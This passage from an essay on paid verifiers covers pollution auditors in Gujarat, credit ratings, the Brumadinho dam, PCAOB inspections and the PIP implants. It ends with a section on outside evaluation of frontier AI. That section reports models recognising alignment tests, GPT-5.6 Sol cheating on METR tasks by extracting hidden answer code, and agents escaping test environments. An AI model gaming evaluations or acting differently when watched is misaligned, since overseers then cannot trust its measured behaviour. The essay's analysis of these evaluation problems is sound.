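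Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The pollution board's penalties probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear even from an honest audit.

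### Which part of the package worked?

This experiment did not separately test whether companies should stop paying their own auditors, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they should. Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also thought that some of the changes would fail on their own. Auditors could accept higher pay without doing more work if nobody checked them. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks would have to outweigh the business that auditors gain from a reputation for leniency.

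The accuracy bonus and the back-checks probably each had an effect of their own. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, presumably because they had learned that they could be back-checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

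Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, which funded the study, the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015. Software introduced that March assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the scheme also requires checks on auditors' accuracy, and describes the changes as some of those in the study. The experiment can't show whether such a scheme keeps working for a decade. The researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

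India's national rules for environmental audits, issued in August 2025, also require random assignment. But according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a government officer's report prevails if the officer and an auditor disagree, and nobody has to publish the audits. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the system. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs a central fund for fees, so that companies no longer pay their auditors directly.

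### Believing the client

This section has so far covered verifiers who know the truth and decide whether to report it. Psychologists have found that working for a client can also change what people believe.

In a 2002 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in which students read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors privately estimated the company's value, and earned more if their estimate was close to the value chosen by impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates that were on average 30% higher than the buyers' auditors did.

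*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) also found that working for an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests they believed what they said. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, harsher penalties for dishonesty will only partly help, since these auditors don't think they are being dishonest.

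It is unclear how much of this applies to real audits, because students playing auditors have no licence to lose and no colleague who will review their work. The 2002 article also reports a test in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined being hired by the company were about 30% more likely to accept its accounting than those who imagined working for an outside investor. This shows that professional training doesn't remove the bias, but these auditors also faced no consequences for a wrong answer. In another laboratory study, King (2002) found that the bias disappeared when the people playing auditors belonged to a group that put social pressure on them to follow its norms. An audit firm could have the same effect if its norms favour accuracy over keeping clients happy.

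The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, so unconscious bias was probably not their main problem. But they were measuring smoke and waste water. An auditor choosing an insurer's reserve from a range of $51 million to $71 million has much more room to be sincerely wrong in the client's favour.

### When customers can shop around

Car owners in many places must have their vehicle's emissions tested, and can choose which garage does it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Competition normally leads businesses to give customers more of what they want, and many of these customers want a lenient test, which exposes other people to more pollution.

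The researchers did not assign competitors to garages at random, so differences between neighbourhoods might explain part of the pattern. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which makes leniency a more convincing explanation. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* also argues that the problem is worse when rules restrict competition on price, because garages then have fewer other ways to attract customers. This suggests that Gujarat's fixed fee could have done harm if plants had remained free to choose their auditors.

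Credit ratings offer a rare comparison of verifiers' judgments before and after a change in who pays. Investors once paid the agencies for bond ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

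S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had a stronger conflict of interest, either because the issuer was likely to pay high fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A general change in S&P's methods is therefore a less likely explanation. But the higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before.

Investors have preferences too, since an investor who owns a bond wants it rated highly and one who has bet against it wants a low rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards their clients' positions, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias.

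The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that ratings paid for by issuers are less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even in the mortgage-related markets at the centre of the 2008 crisis, higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies mostly ranked the securities in the right order, but not that they set the ratings at the right level, because an agency that inflated every rating by the same amount would also get the order right.

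### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam that held waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest producers of iron ore. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified that the dam was stable.

In May 2018 one of its engineers wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of the required safety factor, and that strictly speaking they could not sign the declaration. Refusing would have forced the mine to stop work. He expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway.

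A safety factor compares a structure's strength with the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the verge of failing. The engineers had wanted a factor of at least 1.3 for the risk that the wet waste would suddenly flow like a liquid. They calculated 1.09 and still certified the dam. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes an allegation that they switched to new, faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to certify the dam. Brazilian prosecutors also allege that Vale dropped another engineering firm, Tractebel, because it would not certify the dam.

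TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. Experts hired by Vale's lawyers reported in 2019 that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it failed. That may explain why nobody evacuated the area that day, but it is a poor defence of the certificate, because the engineers were concerned about their calculations. The email suggests that the engineers had the evidence and understood it.

The incentive model fits the case fairly well. TÜV SÜD had revenue of about €2.5 billion in 2018, so the group had little reason to take such a risk for one Brazilian client, but the engineers who dealt with Vale had more to lose by refusing. This does not show that money decided the matter, and the courts have yet to establish what happened.

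Criminal hearings in Brazil began on 23 February 2026 with 17 defendants and will continue into 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2026). In April the country's Superior Court of Justice revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, whom a lower court had removed as a defendant for lack of evidence (Agência Brasil, 2026). Three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale asked the same court to end the proceedings against them, and it scheduled their appeals for June (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026).

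In Germany, about 1,400 claimants want some €600 million from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by their law firm, Pogust Goodhead. That is about a quarter of TÜV SÜD's 2018 revenue. After three days of hearings in May, the firm reported that the Munich court would hear technical experts and witnesses. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reported on 1 December that the engineers who had certified the dam would testify in Munich. The city's prosecutors expect to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027, eight years after the collapse.

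### What holds a paid verifier back

Client-paid audits still have value because verifiers have a reputation to protect as well as fees to earn. Clients pay for a verifier's credibility, so a scandal over one client can make its signature less valuable to all the others.

Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) tested this using the scandal at ComROAD, a German technology company that had invented most of its sales. KPMG had audited it. As the news came out, the share prices of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3% relative to the market, and more clients than usual left KPMG. German investors found it hard to sue auditors at the time, so reputation probably explains the reaction better than fear of lawsuits.

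Even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation works better in markets with a few large firms, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight.

Concern for reputation and fear of liability deter verifiers only if their errors might be discovered, and discovery can take a long time. In the invented audit firm, a partner who expects to retire in five years has little to fear from a lawsuit eight years away. Most errors never cause a disaster, so they may never be discovered. If the dam at Brumadinho had held, outsiders would probably never have learned about the engineers' doubts.

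Paying verifiers from public funds ends their reliance on fees from the firms they check, but it doesn't remove other pressures. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A public inspector can take a bribe or give in to a politician who wants a factory to stay open. Public agencies also can't easily pay enough to keep experts whom industry wants to hire.

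### Careers and shared outlook

An inspector who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason to please it now. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings before they left. But the prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend clients against it had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill. The effect seems to depend on whether the future employer values leniency or expertise. Banning all such moves would prevent some favours but make it harder to recruit people who understand the industry.

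The law professor James Kwak described a subtler influence in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators are more likely to accept an industry's view if they identify with its people, regard them as having higher status, or know them socially. This matters most when an issue is too complex for the evidence to settle and regulators have to decide whom to believe. Before 2008, for example, many American financial regulators shared bankers' confidence that markets would manage risk well.

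Cultural capture is hard to prove because a regulator who agrees with a bank may have absorbed its assumptions over years of friendly meetings, or may have heard a good argument. Kwak's account is still useful because it covers verifiers who don't expect a fee or a job from the company. Assigning auditors at random would do little to prevent cultural capture if every auditor on the list had trained at the same schools and worked in the same industry. An agency would need to recruit some people from outside the field, or ask someone to argue against the industry's view before the agency decides.

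## Who checks the verifiers, and how often are they wrong?

In Gujarat, back-checkers could measure the same chimney a couple of weeks after the auditor. Repeating the audit of a large company would take months, so the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, reads the auditors' files instead. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 US-listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years.

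### What the inspectors look for

Inspectors reviewed 64 of KPMG's audits in 2025, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). They chose 48 mainly because they thought the accounts were more likely than usual to contain a material error, and 12 at random so the firm could not predict every choice. A separate team picked the other four to study topics such as the work KPMG sends to offshore centres. The inspectors read only part of each file, usually the part about the most difficult or important figures.

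Their most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, named after a section of the report. It means the firm signed its opinion on the accounts, or on the company's internal controls, without enough evidence to support it. KPMG had such deficiencies in eight of the 64 audits, or 13%.

This does not mean that 13% of the accounts were false, because an auditor who fails to check the value of a company's stock has broken the rules even if the value is right. Inspectors often can't tell whether the value was right, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public statements, not its books. Only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led to a restatement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The center, which represents the audit profession, cites this figure as reassurance. But if a company fooled its auditor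 with forged documents, an inspector who reads the same documents may be fooled too.

The 13% also doesn't describe KPMG's audits in general, since the inspectors mostly chose risky ones. The 12 audits chosen at random are more informative about the overall rate, and none had a Part I.A deficiency, but 12 is too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even if inspectors would find such a deficiency in 22% of all KPMG's audits, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of finding none in a random sample of 12.

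Readers don't learn which companies had the deficient audits, because the report calls them "Issuer A" and so on. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months.

### From 26% to 8%

The combined Part I.A rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. It stayed at 26% in 2023 and fell to 20% in 2024 (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*), then to 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years.

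George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculated a chance of about one in 14,000 that the Big Four's latest fall was random. If the earlier improvement had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The calculation makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits got better, inspections got softer, or inspectors chose different audits.

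Kramer's suspicion rests mostly on what was happening to the PCAOB. The House voted to abolish it in 2025, but the Senate removed that provision. Its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, later replaced all but one member of the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, and that new administrations often change the board. The 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026)), and the inspections division lost $6 million (Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions had already fallen from 51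 to 37 in 2025.

The dates on the inspection reports are odd too. In 2026 the PCAOB dated KPMG's and Deloitte's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, whereas all four had the same date the year before. A firm can privately ask the board to change a draft report, and can then appeal to the SEC. Kramer thinks the board may have removed some of the staff's findings, though he admits this is speculation. The law keeps the process secret, so the PCAOB might be unable to rebut him even if he is wrong.

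EY offers a simpler explanation, calling its inspection result a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The Center for Audit Quality also credits the firms with real progress, but it weakens its case by warning in the same article that inspection results may not be comparable from year to year.

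The timing partly supports the firms. In September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said early results for the six largest firms showed another fall. Logothetis took office only in February 2026, so the new board can't have caused the whole improvement. But Botic gave no figures, and Williams had already left.

The improvement extended well beyond the Big Four. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%, and smaller American firms improved a lot. Inspectors favouring the most powerful firms would not explain this. More lenient inspections of all firms might, but the rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%.

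Results in other countries have been getting worse. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators surveys inspections of the six largest networks, and its members found at least one problem in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025. That was up from 34% in 2024 and 26% in 2022, but below the 47% in 2014, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). National regulators choose audits differently and may count different things as findings, so the 35% is not directly comparable with the American 8%. Still, the American and international rates have moved in opposite directions, perhaps because American firms spent money on improvements that their foreign partners did not make, or because the PCAOB became easier on American firms.

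Audits probably did improve, since the rate was falling before the SEC replaced the board. But it is unknown how much of the drop from 20% to 8% reflects better work, and in October 2026 Logothetis said the PCAOB was still trying to identify the causes. Comparing the staff's draft findings with the published ones would help answer this. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of the firms' clients ask to see both, which the PCAOB's rules allow.

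The dispute also matters for the PCAOB's future budget. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* argues that if rising deficiency rates once justified a larger budget, falling ones should justify a smaller one. This is logical if the rate measures only audit quality, but the rate also depends on how hard inspectors look. Under this rule, an inspectorate that wants more money has a reason to find more faults, and a government that wants to shrink the inspectorate has a reason to prefer that inspectors find fewer.

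Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' internal assessments to identify risky audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know a lot about their own weaknesses, and the change might let the PCAOB inspect more audits. But the FAA relied on Boeing in a similar way with the 737 MAX and missed the problems with its MCAS flight-control software.

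### How much fraud stays hidden?

Inspectors can't count the frauds that auditors miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated the number in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, who were afraid of taking on another Enron, and journalists and investors were suspicious of these companies too. Frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were therefore more likely to come out.

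Suppose that 3% of former Andersen clients turn out to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's clients, then 3% is the true rate everywhere, and normal scrutiny catches one fraud in three:

share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients.

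The economists compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.34 for corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors. Combining the two, they estimated that about a third of fraud is normally detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

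They then applied this to the securities frauds that investors had alleged in lawsuits. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud of this kind that later came out. The estimated total is

3.4% / 0.33 ≈ 10% of large companies,

with a range of 7% to 14%. Nearly all such lawsuits end in settlements, so courts had not established that these companies intended to deceive anyone.

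If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other auditors' clients, the estimate exaggerates how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues tested for this with eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting from before the collapse, and none showed Andersen's clients to be significantly worse. Eisenberg and Macey had reached a similar conclusion about restatements. The two groups also looked alike again in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, which suggests that Andersen's clients were not in businesses more prone to fraud.

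The other assumption, that every fraud at these companies was exposed, is almost certainly false. If some stayed hidden, the true amount of fraud is higher than the economists' figure, which is why they call it a lower bound.

The 10% estimate is less solid than the finding that a lot of fraud goes undetected. It takes a detection rate based on auditors' discoveries and corrected accounts and applies it to securities lawsuits, a different category. Using the ratio for those lawsuits, 0.47, would give about 7%. New auditors may also have corrected debatable figures to protect themselves, and each such correction makes normal scrutiny look less effective. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), estimated that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud.

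Even the lower figures are far higher than a reader of PCAOB reports would guess from one restatement in 312 audits. The period studied included the Enron scandal and was mostly before PCAOB inspections began, so fraud may be less common now.

### Do inspections make audits better?

Some foreign governments used to bar the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. He found that the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The comparison is useful because governments, not audit firms, decided which auditors could be inspected, but countries that refuse inspectors may differ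 in other ways.

Investors seem to trust reported profits more when auditors are inspected. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors. This doesn't prove that the extra trust was justified.

Daniel Aobdia (2018) studied individual inspected audits and found that auditors worked harder after the PCAOB reported a serious deficiency, including on other audits. Some of that work may only have produced more documentation, the danger Michael Power described. But the three studies reach similar conclusions using different comparisons, so inspections probably do improve audits.

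### KPMG gets the list

Auditors could also do better in inspections by finding out which audits the inspectors will choose. In the 2014 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits it examined. The next year KPMG hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, passed on information while seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. A third, Jeffrey Wada, leaked further lists in 2016 and 2017 while hoping KPMG would hire him.

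Senior KPMG partners used the 2016 list to have staff review the files for the bank audits the PCAOB had chosen to inspect. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these banks, but auditing rules gave it 45 days to finish assembling the paperwork. The inspectors would therefore have seen better files than those for KPMG's other audits.

The PCAOB learned of the leak from KPMG. In early 2017 a KPMG partner who had received advance notice of an inspection reported it internally, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for the leak and for its auditors' cheating on internal training tests. A jury convicted Wada and KPMG's former head of audit quality, David Middendorf, and the judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison and Middendorf to a year and a day. Prosecutors later dropped the criminal case after an appeals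 court ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws used in the KPMG prosecution.

Nobody at KPMG had to bribe the PCAOB's leaders. The firm only had to be an attractive employer for people who knew the list.

### The implants from PIP

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. From about 2001, it filled most of the implants with a cheap gel made from industrial silicone, which no authority had approved for use in the body.

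The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP since 1997. European law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to assess breast implants before the manufacturer could sell them. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and the documents describing the implant's design. It did not certify that each batch contained the approved gel, though a patient who saw the European CE mark on the packaging would probably have thought that somebody had checked this.

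Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit, according to the European Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. Employees removed the containers of industrial silicone and the documents that mentioned them.

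TÜV Rheinland could have exposed the fraud with the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors use. PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and comparing purchases with sales requires no medical knowledge. An unannounced visit or a laboratory test of a few implants might also have worked. In March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, inspectors from the French health regulator visited the factory and discovered the substitution.

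A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. The claims against TÜV Rheinland were harder to settle, because the company said PIP had deceived it too and that it had done what the rules required. A court in Toulon found the company liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in 2015. France's highest court annulled the appeal court's decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Disputes about compensation continued.

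The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim that year, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients.

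European regulators have since made it much harder for manufacturers to prepare for inspections as PIP did. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies, which certify devices, make an unannounced visit at least every three years. The medical devices regulation of 2017, which took effect for most purposes in 2021, made surprise visits compulsory, but only once every five years. The certifier must test a sample of products during the visit or take one from the market. PIP used the industrial gel for about nine years, so even the five-year rule would have produced at least one surprise visit, though the inspectors might not have opened the right container.

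### Who certifies a certifier?

A German public authority had designated TÜV Rheinland as a notified body and supervised its work. In many other fields, an accreditation body does this job by checking whether a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial enough to issue certificates. It might, for example, check a company that certifies factories' quality systems.

An accreditation body's assessors compare the certifier's procedures with an international standard, examine staff qualifications and read a sample of files. They also watch the certifier's inspectors at work on some visits. If they find serious problems, the body can suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. European law allows only one national accreditation body in each country, so certifiers cannot shop around at home for a lenient one, as car owners do for a lenient garage. The law also forbids the body to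 compete with the certifiers it checks. Accreditation bodies from other countries review its work.

Accreditation is good at exposing certifiers who lack qualified staff or skip required steps, but much worse at finding out whether their certificates are true. Inspectors behave better when an assessor is watching, and a file showing eight announced visits would have looked complete to an assessor if the rules had not required unannounced ones. Certifiers normally pay for their own accreditation, although an accreditor with no domestic competitor has less reason to fear losing their business. Some proposals for overseeing AI auditors would use accreditation, while others are modelled on the PCAOB.

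After PIP, European countries began to assess notified bodies jointly, using teams that included experts from other countries and the Commission. Outsiders are less likely to share the national authority's friendships and habits. But the teams mostly judge certifiers by their procedures and files. To measure how often certifiers are wrong, they would have to retest the products, as the back-checkers did with chimneys.

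### Where the chain ends

However many layers of checking there are, the top one is unchecked. The SEC oversees the PCAOB and Congress oversees the SEC, but a shared interest or outlook can affect more than one layer. The SEC's chief accountant and the PCAOB's chair are both former EY partners, and the chief accountant can rule on a firm's appeal against an inspection finding. Kramer asks whether the two stayed out of decisions about EY, and neither agency has said. He does not show that either official did anything improper.

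Outsiders could ask that question only because the PCAOB has to publish its inspection reports. Publication costs little and lets people with no official role notice a strange pattern, though they still can't see what the inspectors left out.

Whistleblowers can reveal what verifiers miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined how frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees often know about a fraud without having to look for it, but they risk their careers by reporting it. The case of Boeing's designees shows how easily a company can discourage employees from speaking up.

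Courts can force companies and verifiers to hand over their files, which few other outsiders can do. But courts are slow, and someone has to bring a case. The women with PIP implants could not sue over the gel until they knew about it, and more than a decade later French courts were still deciding who should pay.

Some errors come to light only when the product fails. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and PIP could not hide its ruptured implants from surgeons who had no connection with the company. But the surgeons had to notice that one brand was failing more often than others, and by the time the regulator acted, PIP had been using the wrong gel for nine years.

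## What must an outside evaluator of AI take on trust?

TÜV Rheinland could have learned whether a PIP implant contained the approved gel by sending a single one to a laboratory, but no laboratory test can show whether an AI model is safe. Outside evaluators give the model tasks, read what it writes, and ask its developer about everything they can't see. The models that worry them most come from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI.

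### The five obstacles again

An accountant may have too many invoices to check, but a list of them exists. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its possible inputs. Evaluators often have only black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers but can't look inside it. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testing a sample of prompts this way can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend on how evaluators prompt the model.

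Suppose evaluators pick 10,000 typical conversations at random and the model never helps with a cyberattack. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it would help in fewer than 3 in 10,000 such conversations. If users have 100 million such conversations a day, that still allows almost 30,000 failures daily. Attackers also don't pick their prompts at random, and someone who finds a wording that works will keep using it.

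Evaluators also lack an agreed measure of safety. There was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit in September 2026, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Even a narrow question, such as how well a model can break into a simulated computer network, has no single answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Such a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so an evaluator with little money will tend to underestimate the danger.

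The developer controls most of the evidence and, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, decides who gets access to its models and in what form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggle to judge whether the safeguards there work. In recent incidents, AI agents escaped from closed test environments and reached outside computers before anyone independent had properly examined those systems.

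Training is especially hard to check because its details are trade secrets. For example, if the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill. An outsider usually can't search the data to find out.

Finally, evaluators cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model will cause one, so they assess whether it is capable of causing one and leave a margin for the next model. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, spent three weeks in 2025 evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. Some of the dangers it looked for could arise while a company uses a model internally, or if someone steals it. METR noted in the system card, the document OpenAI released with the model, that if it had found such a danger, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access.

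### A product that may notice the test

An AI model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Accounts and plutonium don't react to an inspector, although people can falsify the accounts or move the plutonium before the inspector arrives. In 2015, American regulators exposed a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

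Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wanted. Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to delete some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reported that in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised a test of its alignment, against 0% of comparison samples. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on the test.

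Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly work out that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. In some scenarios the model's reasoning became so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether it thought it was being tested. According to a second-hand account in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was aware of being tested.

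More tests of the same kind don't help much, because they all look like tests to the model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit lab Transluce, objected that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator would ideally run tests and sample ordinary use, but only the developer and its customers have access to ordinary conversations.

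Transluce found in August 2026 that models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effect was small on average. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt said this is no longer visible in newer models.

### Eleven hours or 270?

These problems combined in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for its coding software and its updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

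METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths and estimates its "time horizon", the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 15 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

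METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). This may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

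METR's highest estimate of what the model could do is about 24 times its lowest, and METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. An auditor checking an insurance reserve estimated at between $51 million and $71 million has an easier job, because the top of that range is only about 1.4 times the bottom.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, that it would not make fully automated AI research possible, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level of self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based its view of the model's capabilities on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The trend is useful evidence because METR has measured many earlier models itself, but it can't show whether this model departed from it. The benchmark scores could have shown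 such a departure, but they came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

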